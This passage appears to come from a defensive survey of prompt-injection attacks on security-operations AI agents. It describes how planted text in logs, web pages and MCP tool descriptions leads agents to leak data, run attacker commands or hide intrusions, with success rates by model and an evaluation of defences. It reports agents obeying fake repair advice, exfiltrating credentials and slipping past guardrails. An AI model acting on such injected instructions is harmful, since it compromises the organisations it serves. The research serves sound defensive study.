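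How much an assistant can leak depends on what it can read. An assistant without tools can leak only what other software has put in its context. If an analyst asks about requests blocked that morning, that context is mostly text the attackers sent. An agent that can search the SIEM can fetch anything its account may read, so an attacker can inject an instruction to retrieve passwords or records of open cases.

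The third condition doesn't apply to someone with a stolen analyst account, who can read the answer on the screen.

### Ways out

| Channel | What carries the data | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | The image's web address | The analyst's screen loads the image, usually without a click |
| Link in the answer | The link's web address | The analyst clicks |
| Web or enrichment lookup | The address or domain name that the agent looks up | The agent calls the tool |
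| Ticket, email or report | The text itself | The attacker can read it at the other end |
| Another logging tool | The values that the agent passes to the tool | The attacker runs the tool or can read its records |

The first three channels work because a web address can contain data. A server receives the page name and anything after it with each request, so if a model writes an access key into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker gets the key as soon as any software requests that address.

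Developers can switch off images and links in an assistant's answers with little loss of function. Lookups are much harder to give up because SOCs rely on enrichment, which means adding outside information about an address, domain or file to an alert. A reputation service that only checks its own database doesn't contact the attacker, but one that visits the page or looks up the domain name may send the attacker's server whatever the model put in the web address or domain name.

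*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines link previews, which include a page's title and a snippet of its text. In a local test system, preview text from a malicious page made an agent send sensitive data from its context in outbound requests. An analyst could cause the same kind of leak just by asking an assistant what page a suspicious link leads to.

A list of permitted domains can limit lookups, but only if the software enforces it. Splunk's AI Toolkit, whose default list was too loose, has a separate setting for enforcement. When that setting is off, agents can connect to any domain, even if the list is strict. The flaw scored 4.3 out of 10 for severity.

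Data can also leak through a vulnerability in the program in which an agent runs. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet, the company behind GhostJacking, found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop that an attacker could have used to send data to a remote server. Anthropic has fixed it.

Outsiders can't normally read tickets and emails, but many help desks send updates to whoever opened a ticket, and that may be the attacker. Security tools can also have outbound features, like the one that passed data out of Nakajima's forensic tool.

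### Gemini Cloud Assist

In December 2024, Tenable told Google about the flaw that let poisoned logs manipulate Gemini Cloud Assist. In the test described in Tenable's *The Trifecta*, researchers sent a web request to a mock victim's cloud function, a small program that runs on demand, with an instruction in the user-agent header. Google Cloud copied the header into its logs. As in Nakajima's attacks, the injected text imitated the end of the field that contained it.

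When the mock victim asked Cloud Assist to explain the entry, the summary contained the attacker's message and a misleading link. The interface hid the injected text unless the user expanded a section called "Additional prompt details". A general question about recent activity could also make the assistant fetch the poisoned entry.

The link in this demonstration was for phishing. The user would have had to open the page and type in their credentials, and the attack did not send out anything the assistant had read. Tenable also described a more serious attack, in which the attacker injects instructions for Cloud Assist to list the customer's public assets or faulty access permissions and put the results in a link. Clicking the link would send the results to the attacker. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" because the assistant had permission to query those assets, but did not report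 doing it.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* rates the flaw as medium risk. In March 2025, Google said it had fixed the issue and that log summaries no longer display clickable links. Users now see the full address as plain text, so a false link is easier to spot and a single click can no longer leak data. The change doesn't stop the model from following instructions in a log, so an attacker could still try to distort the summary.

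Tenable extracted private data from another Gemini product, the general assistant with a browsing tool. Google had already restricted images and links there. Gemini also rejected as suspicious a plain request to send the user's saved information to a website. But its displayed reasoning revealed the format of its internal browsing command. When the researchers copied that format in a test prompt, Gemini requested a page from their server and included the saved information in the URL. Google says it now prevents this in indirect injections.

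The two flaws together don't demonstrate theft from cloud logs. Tenable lists three Google services that Cloud Assist could call, for assets, monitoring and recommendations, and none of them is a web browser.

### GrafanaGhost

Grafana is an open-source program that displays data from many sources, including logs and business figures, on dashboards. In April 2026, the security company Noma reported a way to steal that data through Grafana's AI assistant.

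SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* describes an attack that sent data out through an image request. The injected text told the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server, with the victim's data in the image's address. Grafana was supposed to block images from outside domains, but the function that checked addresses had a flaw. The model also had guardrails against prompts containing image code, but Noma found a keyword that made the model treat the instruction as legitimate.

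Noma said the theft needed "zero user interaction", and CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* and The CyberWire's *Ghosted by Grafana* (2026) repeated the claim. Grafana Labs disputes it. Its security chief, Joe McManus, said the user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it warned about them. According to a summary on daily.dev, Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and gave the user no visible warning.

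The attack probably needed some user action, though perhaps only the ordinary work of looking at logs. "Fewer than two steps" could mean one, and SecurityWeek's account begins with a user interacting with a log entry. Whether the assistant warned the user matters more, and the two companies contradict each other about that.

They do agree that the image check was faulty, so GrafanaGhost is good evidence that an outward channel was open. It is weaker evidence that the assistant would have used that channel without encouragement. Grafana Labs quickly patched the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust said that much depends on the installation, including whether its AI features are on and whether it restricts outbound traffic.

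### Log-To-Leak

An attacker can also steal data through a tool call that appears to be routine record-keeping. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents connected to tools through MCP. The injected text is in a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn what the tool does, and not in a log as the title might suggest.

The attacker runs an MCP server that the user has enabled alongside others. One of its tools has a description telling the agent to finish the user's task, then call a second tool that supposedly keeps logs. If the legitimate calls are $t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}$ and the final answer is $r$, the attack changes

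$$\langle t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}, r \rangle \quad \text{into} \quad \langle t^{(1)}, \dots, t^{(k)}, t_{\log}, r \rangle.$$

The agent is meant to pass the logging tool the user's question, the name of the server that handled the last legitimate call, that server's response and the agent's answer. The user still gets an answer, so checking whether the agent completed its task would not reveal the theft.

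Hu and colleagues used 555 requests across five MCP servers, for code hosting (GitHub), maps (Mapbox), payments (PayPal), market data (YFinance) and browser control (Playwright). They averaged the results over five versions of the injected text. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the logging tool immediately before giving its answer.

| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
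|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | No valid tool calls | No valid tool calls |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call on two of the servers, so its failures there don't show whether it resists the attack. On the other servers, it complied every time. These rates are far higher than those for text in tool results in the public competition described earlier, perhaps because agents are supposed to find instructions in a tool's description. Legitimate descriptions often specify when and how to call a tool.

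The injected text had four parts: when to call the logging tool, the tool's name, an official-sounding reason for the call and a claim that it was mandatory. With GPT-4o on GitHub, naming the tool alone worked at most 12.4% of the time, while the best version with all four parts worked 66.8% of the time. Timing seemed to matter a great deal, since the best version with only the other three parts worked 34.3% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, because a logging call made too early would have counted as a failure even if it leaked data.

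Claude Sonnet 4 needed much less persuasion. A simpler instruction, without the four-part structure, worked at least 98.9% of the time on every server.

A successful call did not always deliver all four items correctly. Among successful attacks, the items' average accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 95.6%, depending on the model and server. With an average of 76.6%, the server's response, which is often the most valuable item, could have been right only about 6% of the time if the other three items were always right. With an average of 95.6%, it must have been right at least 82% of the time.

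In 16 of the 18 combinations with valid tool calls, the attack changed the task completion rate by less than seven percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the attack would go unnoticed on YFinance and Playwright, where agents completed under a quarter of tasks even without an attack. Both exceptions involved GPT-5, whose completion rate fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 on Mapbox, which a user might notice.

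Three defences reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o on GitHub only slightly, from 62.6% to 55–60%. A detector that looked for instructions flagged 91% of the injected tool descriptions but also 86% of the harmless ones, so it would have rejected most legitimate tools.

The four models are old, but the attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hu and colleagues tried one configuration of each, so their tests show that the attack can work in real products, but not how often it does.

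None of the tests involved a SOC. The nearest equivalent would be a SOC agent connected to an outside server for checking suspicious addresses. If an attacker controlled that server, its tool description could make the agent pass on the results of a SIEM search. An extra logging call might look normal in a SOC, where people expect a record of every action. The host program could stop the attack by asking for approval before each new kind of call.

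### Leakage between customers

A managed security provider has good reason to search all its customers' logs at once, because an address used to attack one customer may also appear in other customers' logs. An assistant that runs this search may put records from many customers into one context, along with any text that an attacker has planted in one customer's logs.

The attacker could also be a customer, or an intruder with access to a customer's mailbox, who would receive the data in the provider's own incident report. Instructions injected into customer A's logs could make the assistant include details from customer B's records in A's report, which the provider would then send to A. Blocking images, links and outside lookups would not prevent this. The provider could give the assistant only one customer's records at a time, but it would then need another way to answer questions that span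 customers.

The closest demonstration is Tenable's typed attack on its Copilot Studio test agent, which was not a security assistant.

Shared services can also leak data between customers when no language model is involved. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* (2026) describes a critical flaw in a Microsoft service for querying large amounts of data, including logs. An attacker could build a dashboard in their own account, fill it with malicious queries and use the sharing feature to steal another customer's data. The attacker had no permission to read that data, so the queries presumably ran with the victim's rights. An assistant built on such a service would have the same weakness, even if its model ignored every injected instruction.

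The software that connects users to an agent can also be a weak point. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw in the gateway of its Azure troubleshooting agent. The affected part uses SignalR, Microsoft's system for sending live messages to connected programs. An attacker could exploit a leak there to read an agent's findings as it reports them, without needing to influence the model.

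## Execution of commands chosen by the attacker

An attacker who can choose the commands an agent runs can change the defender's systems without having an account on any of them. In the most serious cases, called remote code execution, the agent runs the attacker's own program. Nakajima's forensic agent did this when it started a remote-control program on the machine it was investigating.

### What turns text into execution

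Suppose an agent is investigating the blocked web request from the earlier example, and the attacker has used the browser field to recommend a command. If the agent's only tool searches the SIEM, the agent cannot run the command. If it also has a tool that blocks an address, the attacker can at most influence which address it blocks. But some agents have a tool that passes whatever the model writes to a command line, and an attacker can ask such an agent to do almost anything.

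The agent's account also needs the right to make changes. An account that can only read logs can't grant new permissions or install software, even if the model issues the command.

An attacker's command may also be harder to notice when the user's request already requires the agent to run commands. An engineer who asks the agent to find out why a website is failing and fix it expects it to run several, whereas an analyst who asks for a summary gives it little reason to run any.

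Agents that maintain servers and cloud systems often combine free-form tools, broad permissions and repair tasks. They differ slightly from SOC assistants but read many of the same logs, which outsiders can write to in the same ways.

### Why fake repair advice is hard to reject

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes attacks on agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. The agents usually flagged conventional injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, as suspicious because these conflict with the agent's task. They often accepted a log entry that gave a false diagnosis of an error and suggested a fix, which seemed to help with the task.

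The planted text gives a plausible cause for an error and suggests a repair that would weaken the system. The attacker also causes the incident, so they can make both the cause and the repair fit it. In one test, a program sent faulty requests to a social-network application, which logged the errors together with text from the requests. The surge in errors also set off the alert that started the agent. The planted text attributed the errors to an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a software source chosen by the attacker.

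The agent, which used GPT-4o, first checked the system's performance figures, then fetched the web server's logs and read the planted text. It adopted the diagnosis and repair that the text proposed. It also looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. A person reviewing the diagnosis would have found the version correct, which might have made the rest more convincing.

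The attacker doesn't need to know which fields the application logs. The program put the text in many parts of each request, and 120 requests produced 29 records containing it.

The repair may not look malicious either. In another of Pasquini and colleagues' examples, the text recommends downgrading a database to a version with a known security flaw. Administrators sometimes downgrade databases for good reasons, and genuine error messages also suggest commands.

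### Security-testing agents

Some agents have tasks that make running suspicious commands seem even more natural. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, a framework for agents that look for security flaws and exploit them. Rynning had discovered and reported the weakness, and Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

In the main demonstration, the agent examined a web server controlled by the attacker. A page on the server contained a note, worded like a system message, with an encoded command and a claim that the page was vulnerable. The agent decoded the command, treated it as evidence of a vulnerability and prepared to run it. The researchers intercepted the command because it would have given the attacker control of the tester's machine. In another demonstration, the agent sent its environment variables, settings that often include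 access keys, to the server.

The researchers tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, which counts a version as successful if it worked at least once. The two most direct versions worked every time, while one hidden in comments worked seven times out of ten.

CAI had wrapped the server's responses in markers instructing the model to treat them as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the model took these markers as a sign that the content was trustworthy. This is possible, but they report no comparison of the same attacks with and without the markers. As in Nakajima's attacks, some of the pages also contained a forged end marker, which could instead explain why the attacks on CAI succeeded.

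None of the 140 attempts worked after the researchers added several defences. Some of the defences look for phrases used in these attacks, so the result is weak evidence that an attacker who changes the wording would also fail.

A SOC agent that visits a suspicious server during an investigation faces the same risk. It may be less likely to run what it finds there, because its task is to assess the server, not exploit it.

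### LogJack

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents run commands planted in cloud logs. The benchmark has 42 entries: 32 contain an attack and 10 are harmless. Shah stored them in a real Amazon cloud account as application logs, error reports, build output and records of account activity. An attacker could plant such text without access to the account, because applications often log the input that made them fail.

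Some of the planted commands would give an account more permissions, steal data, change settings or create new resources. Six would run the attacker's own code. A few entries contain a blatant override, while others present the command as a step in a fake numbered repair procedure. A third group splits the command over several lines or places it inside structured data.

The agents had three tools for reading records and two that accepted free-form commands. Shah's software intercepted every command, so none of them ran. Eight models worked under three prompts:

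- The active prompt described a debugging assistant that could run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- The passive prompt added that the assistant should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.
- The encouraged prompt told the assistant to carry out any fix it identified.

Each model handled each entry five times per prompt, which gives 160 attack trials for each combination of model and prompt. Shah counted a trial as verbatim execution when the first dangerous command the model issued matched the planted one word for word. A second measure, the influence rate, counts trials with any dangerous command, including commands the model devised itself.

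| Model | Verbatim, active | Any dangerous command, active | Verbatim, passive | Attacker's code, active | Attacker's code, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 29 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 8 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
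| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 15 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 5 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Remote code execution succeeded on six of the eight models, all but Anthropic's two. GPT-4o resisted one blatant override in all five trials, but it ran a command attributed to a fake repair procedure in all five trials with another entry. Devstral widened an account's permissions in all five trials and explained, "The resolution is documented in the logs." Both results fit the explanation that repair advice works because it resembles what the agent is looking for.

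Telling the agent only to report cut verbatim execution to below 2% on seven of the eight models, a large effect for one added instruction. But the agent still had its tools, and Llama ran the planted command in 48 of 160 trials. The planted fix can also end up in the agent's report, where an engineer may carry it out, but Shah counted only commands that the agent issued.

Ordering the agent to carry out fixes had a less consistent effect. Remote code execution became more common on five models, though by only one trial on two of them. On Llama, it fell from 29 trials to 19, and Shah gives no explanation.

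LogJack did not test commercial products, which may restrict commands more tightly than the agents it tested. Shah wrote all the entries by hand and identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns, without checking how accurate the matching was.

### Noticing an attack and acting anyway

Sonnet 4.6 identified an injection in 115 of its 160 active trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 128 and 25. Shah concludes that detecting an attack doesn't stop a model from acting dangerously. The totals alone don't establish this. Sonnet identified no injection in 45 trials and Opus in 32, so each model may have issued all its dangerous commands in those trials.

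Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system. An attacker could exploit this behaviour by adding an obviously malicious part for the model to remove. The verbatim rate excludes such cases because the command no longer matches the planted one, but the influence rate includes them.

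Some models also issued dangerous commands when the logs were harmless. Under the active prompt, Llama did so in 22 of 50 trials (44%) and Opus 4.6 in nine (18%). Some of these logs described incidents that staff had already resolved and listed the repair steps they had taken, so a model may have repeated those steps. There were only ten harmless logs, so two of them could account for all nine of Opus's failures. No model issued a dangerous command on harmless logs under the passive prompt.

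Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on logs containing an attack (15.6%). Fourteen of its 25 dangerous commands in the attack trials copied the planted text, but the other 11 may have been unrelated to it. Sonnet issued no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the planted text probably caused many of its 31 dangerous commands, even though its first dangerous command was never a copy of that text.

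### Filters that miss log entries

Shah also ran the log text through guardrails, which recorded their verdicts without blocking anything.

| Guardrail | Attack entries detected | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 | Caught only a blatant override |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 | |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32 | Also flagged one harmless entry |
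| Amazon's Bedrock guardrail | Not applicable | Does not inspect tool results |

According to Shah, the guardrails detected the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log. Timestamps, service names and error details apparently make the text look like normal operational data. Pasquini and colleagues also report that their false diagnoses got past Prompt Shields and a filter from Meta. A SOC that relies on such a filter should test it on text inside its own logs, because good results on chat messages may not carry over to log data.

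Shah reported the Model Armor bypass to Google, which replied that its reward programme does not cover ways around the safety guardrails in its AI products.

### INFUSE and newer models

Most of the models tested in LogJack were old by late 2026. *INFUSE* (Thuy Dung Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), published in October, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent could run any command in an isolated environment while it worked on tasks such as debugging, setting up servers and fixing security problems. The researchers combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, planting the attack text in files, settings and command output.

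The attack success rate averaged 19.6% across 26,220 attack runs without defences. An attack counted as successful if another model classified the agent's actions as influenced by the planted text, so the rate includes attempts that didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% |
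| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2%, with many runs cut short |

A more capable model was not always safer. GPT-5 followed planted instructions about three times as often as the smaller GPT-5 Nano. It often treated these instructions as required steps and then finished the user's task, which it completed in 94.3% of the runs where it was attacked.

The benchmark records when planted text arrives through a log or an error message, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report separate success rates for those routes. Their results therefore can't show whether newer models handle repair advice in logs better than the models tested in LogJack did.

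One of its published examples comes close. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to remove insecure encryption practices from a project. The output of the agent's first command contained a fake audit notice, which said the agent had to check the project's cloud credentials before changing any code. The agent read the credentials, copied them into a project file and then returned to the task. Agents were not reliably more careful on security-related tasks, and attacks on the six tasks labelled as security work succeeded at rates from 8.5% to 49.1%.

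Guardrails helped somewhat more than they did in LogJack. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, two chat-safety filters reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%. Repeated reminders to follow only the user's original instruction reduced it to 14.3%, although the tests did not cover exactly the same tasks for every model and defence.

The true rates may be higher than the published ones. Human reviewers checked 211 of the runs and found that the judging model had missed 24 of the 60 in which the agent followed the planted text. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so this error rate doesn't apply directly to the whole benchmark.

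### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% and 90%

Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command verbatim in LogJack, yet Tenet reports that its GhostJacking attack through Cloudflare's logs worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running the same model. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The true verbatim rate in LogJack is below 2.3% by Shah's statistics. If the five trials of each entry always gave the same result, leaving only 32 independent tests, the upper limit would still be only about 11%.

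| | LogJack | GhostJacking through Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | A small test program with a short prompt | Claude Code |
| Tools | Free-form cloud and shell commands, all intercepted | A connection that could change the company's Cloudflare settings |
| Task | Investigate a fault and possibly fix it | Review requests that the firewall had blocked |
| Planted text | 32 fixed attack entries, the same for all models | One attack that Tenet had already developed |
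| Success | The first dangerous command copies the planted one | The agent hands the domain to the attacker |
| Result | 0 of 160 | 9 of 10 |

Part of the gap comes from how the two tests define success. LogJack would count the change to the domain's records in Tenet's attack as verbatim execution only if the agent copied a planted command exactly. LogJack's test program also stopped after the first dangerous command, so Sonnet had no chance to copy the planted command later in those 31 trials. Sonnet's 19.4% influence rate is therefore a fairer comparison with Tenet's 90%, although some of the commands it includes may have been useless to an attacker.

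LogJack also averages over all its attack entries, while Tenet reports the rate for one attack. If six entries had made Sonnet issue a dangerous command in every trial, and a seventh had done so once, the total would be exactly 31. A few entries could therefore work nearly every time even though the overall rate is 19.4%, and a real attacker would use those entries.

Tenet could also reword its text when the target refused, as it did in its lab test. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that adapting the planted text over up to ten attempts raised the success rate from 4% to 24% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0% to 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

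The tools and task probably mattered as well. Changing a domain's records is a normal use of a connection to Cloudflare, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet used the set-up Cloudflare recommends. Results for another Claude model, Opus 4.6, varied widely with the setting. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

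Claude Code itself is a less likely cause of Tenet's high rate. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, where only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. However, those tests did not include Sonnet 4.6.

The two results are compatible. Sonnet 4.6 was good at refusing to copy commands from log entries that nobody had tailored to it, but much worse at resisting one attack that Tenet had developed for a particular set-up. Different definitions of success and different planted text probably explain most of the gap, though nobody has run Tenet's text in LogJack's test program to separate these factors. A SOC deciding whether to let an agent change its systems should give more weight to the 90% figure, because a determined attacker can also develop and refine an attack for a particular set-up.

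In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, so both figures may be too high for a SOC that has upgraded.

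## Which defences stop which step

To do harm, an attacker's text has to enter the assistant's context, affect how the model interprets the evidence and change its decision. Some effects also require software to carry out an action or send data out of the organisation. Defences exist for each of these steps, but none prevents every effect.

| Step | Defences | Main cost | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
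| Entering | Filters and escaping | False alarms and lost evidence | Text that resembles normal log data gets through |
| Reading | Marks around untrusted fields, and models trained to resist | Marks cost little, but a cautious model may refuse harmless work | Every effect, at a lower rate |
| Deciding | Fixed answer formats and cited evidence | Less detail, and more for the analyst to check | The model picks the wrong permitted answer or omits an event |
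| Acting | Limited permissions, human approval and checks on where each value came from | Slower responses, and some legitimate actions blocked | Missed attacks, false summaries and false leads |
| Leaving | Blocked outbound traffic, and answers without live links or images | Fewer outside lookups | Every effect except data theft |

### Entering: filters and escaping

A filter searches incoming text for injected instructions, using a list of phrases or a small model trained to recognise them. Escaping replaces characters such as brackets with codes, which makes an attacker's imitation of the end of a log field less convincing. Escaping doesn't alter a false claim of authority, because such a claim needs no special characters.

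Paul and Nandy put a filter at every point where text entered or left any of their six agents. The filter checked each message's structure and length and looked for instructions. The success rate of attacks through tool results fell from 43% to 9.5%. It added about 12 milliseconds per message and had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At that rate, a SOC that screened 100,000 harmless log entries a day would flag 2,300 of them.

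Some filters disrupt harmless tasks far more. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for agents. A filter built on DeBERTa, a small language model, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.0% to 2.3%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 90% to 54%. Log data may be harder to filter than office documents, since the filters in Shah's tests missed nearly all the attacks inside log entries.

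When a filter flags text, the SOC can remove it from the copy the model reads, keep the original record as evidence and raise an alert.

### Reading: marks and trained resistance

Marks around untrusted fields are easy to add, but their effect varies. In the Watchtower study, they considerably reduced the effect of false authority on labels, but most summaries remained vulnerable to forged structure. In the AgentDojo comparison by Liang and colleagues, marks made no useful difference. Attacks succeeded 12.4% of the time with them and 12.0% without.

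A mark only informs the model, which can still follow the marked text. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) therefore contrasts provenance tags in the context with a gate outside the model that checks each proposed action and rejects any type it doesn't recognise. The Emerging Evaluations Project similarly considers a stronger prompt worth having, but not as a primary control.

Training seems to have helped more. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports 949 attacks on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without added defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A low rate can also mean that a model is less capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed only 2.1% of the attacks but completed just 28% of the harmless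 tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that attacks that adapt to the model might still succeed. The older models' figures may not apply to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since released. The wording of an attack also matters, since only tailored cover stories worked on Gemini 4 in Canale's test.

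A model that resists injection may also refuse harmless work. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected features of a benchmark built around prompt injection. If so, real injections in a SOC's evidence could also trigger refusals, which would help an attacker who wanted to stop the model's analysis.

### Deciding: fixed formats and cited evidence

A fixed format limits the model's answer to a few labels or a form with named fields. The evidence on this defence looks contradictory. When Nakajima asked for a fixed JSON answer, attempts to hide evidence never worked on three models and worked 12% of the time on the fourth. In the study by Pandey and Bhujang, false authority succeeded on 33% of labels when answers were fixed, a higher rate than with marks alone.

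The attackers asked for different outputs, which probably explains much of the gap, though neither study tested this. Nakajima planted an instruction to reply with a particular sentence reporting a clean scan, which had no obvious place in the JSON form. Pandey and Bhujang planted an instruction to return "benign", which was already one of the permitted labels. A direct test would be to plant an instruction to return the JSON form's own value for "not suspicious".

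The two studies also applied the format at different times. Nakajima's request specified the format and the investigation steps before the agent read any evidence. In the Watchtower study, software imposed the format on the model's answer after the false claim had influenced it. The models differed as well, so the results can't show how much each factor contributed.

A strict output format is still useful against attacks that need free text. A model that can return only one of three labels can't pass on a stolen password or a misleading link. But it can return the wrong label, which is all an attacker needs to hide an intrusion. Adding an open field for reasons weakens the protection against free-text attacks.

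Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the log fields that support any benign verdict. Ordinary software could then reject a verdict that relied on the browser field, because an outsider can write anything there. They also suggest allowing a model to recommend inaction only when software can check the supporting evidence. They did not test either measure.

Citations are a much weaker defence against omissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that recommends products and cites customer reviews. The citations can support its choice, but they may not reveal why it passed over another product. Similarly, a shift report can leave out the attack even if every citation in it is accurate.

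### Acting: permissions and approval

The strongest controls restrict what an agent can do, but they have little effect on what it writes. Nakajima's forensic agent used Velociraptor, which has an "investigator" role that can collect most of the evidence an analyst needs but can't run commands or use certain server functions. Nakajima reports that this role prevents the attacks that took over machines and sent out data, but not those that hid evidence or blamed a harmless program.

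The role can't prevent the last two because the agent must be able to read evidence and report conclusions to do its job, and reporting a false conclusion requires no extra permissions.

Paul and Nandy found a similar pattern when they gave each agent only the tools for its role. This stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges, but attacks through tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, down from 43%. The restriction added no delay while the agents ran and is useful against command execution, but it does little to prevent false reports.

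Human approval covers actions the agent has permission to take. It slows the response, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The reviewer may also rely on an explanation that the attacker has influenced. A request to disconnect a server should therefore show the original log field next to the assistant's reasons.

Reviewing written conclusions is harder. Nakajima suggests using a checklist to confirm that the answer follows the required format, contains no suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. A false report of "no threat" would pass all three checks. To catch it, the reviewer has to look at the evidence again, which takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

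### Checking where each value came from

Before an agent blocks an address, software can check whether the address came from the SIEM's own source field or from text an outsider wrote. Nguyen's defence against actuator hijacking does this for every value in a privileged action. But it can't detect a missing action. If the model wrongly classifies an attack as benign, it proposes no block, so there is no address to check.

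SIEVE applies a more flexible version to agents in general. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls. The graph records where each value should come from, such as the request or a named field in an earlier result. Ordinary code approves any action that matches the graph exactly. A second model helps score other actions from 0 to 1, mostly on whether the user's task requires them. The system blocks actions that score up to 0.5, approves those that score 0.8 or more, and asks the user about the rest.

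Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with three other defences on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. IPIGuard fixes the sequence of tool calls in advance, DRIFT updates its rules as the agent works, and ARGUS checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each action.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
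|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% |
| IPIGuard | 2.8% | 42.5% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 6.6% | 82.5% | 40.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.7% | 90.0% | 39.1% |
| SIEVE | 5.9% | 97.5% | 43.8% |

IPIGuard allowed the fewest attacks but prevented more than half of the harmless work, while SIEVE preserved nearly all of it. In the last column, which is more relevant to a SOC because hostile text is routine there, SIEVE completed fewer than half of the tasks. Stopping the attacker's action doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the user's task correctly.

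Of the 19 attacks that got past SIEVE, 17 used material the agent was supposed to follow, such as a handoff message, a skill file or a workflow. The attacker had replaced the genuine instructions, so SIEVE had nothing to compare the attacker's version with. Runbooks create the same problem in a SOC. A digital signature could show that a runbook came from an authorised editor, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had stolen that editor's account.

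When another model that knew SIEVE's scoring rules rewrote each attack once, the success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. The increase is small, but a real attacker might revise each attack many more times.

### Leaving: closing the routes out

A defender can block the assistant's outbound traffic except to approved services, and can display its answers as plain text so that images don't load and links don't work. These controls still apply if the model follows the attacker's instruction. Their main drawback is that the assistant can no longer do some outside lookups.

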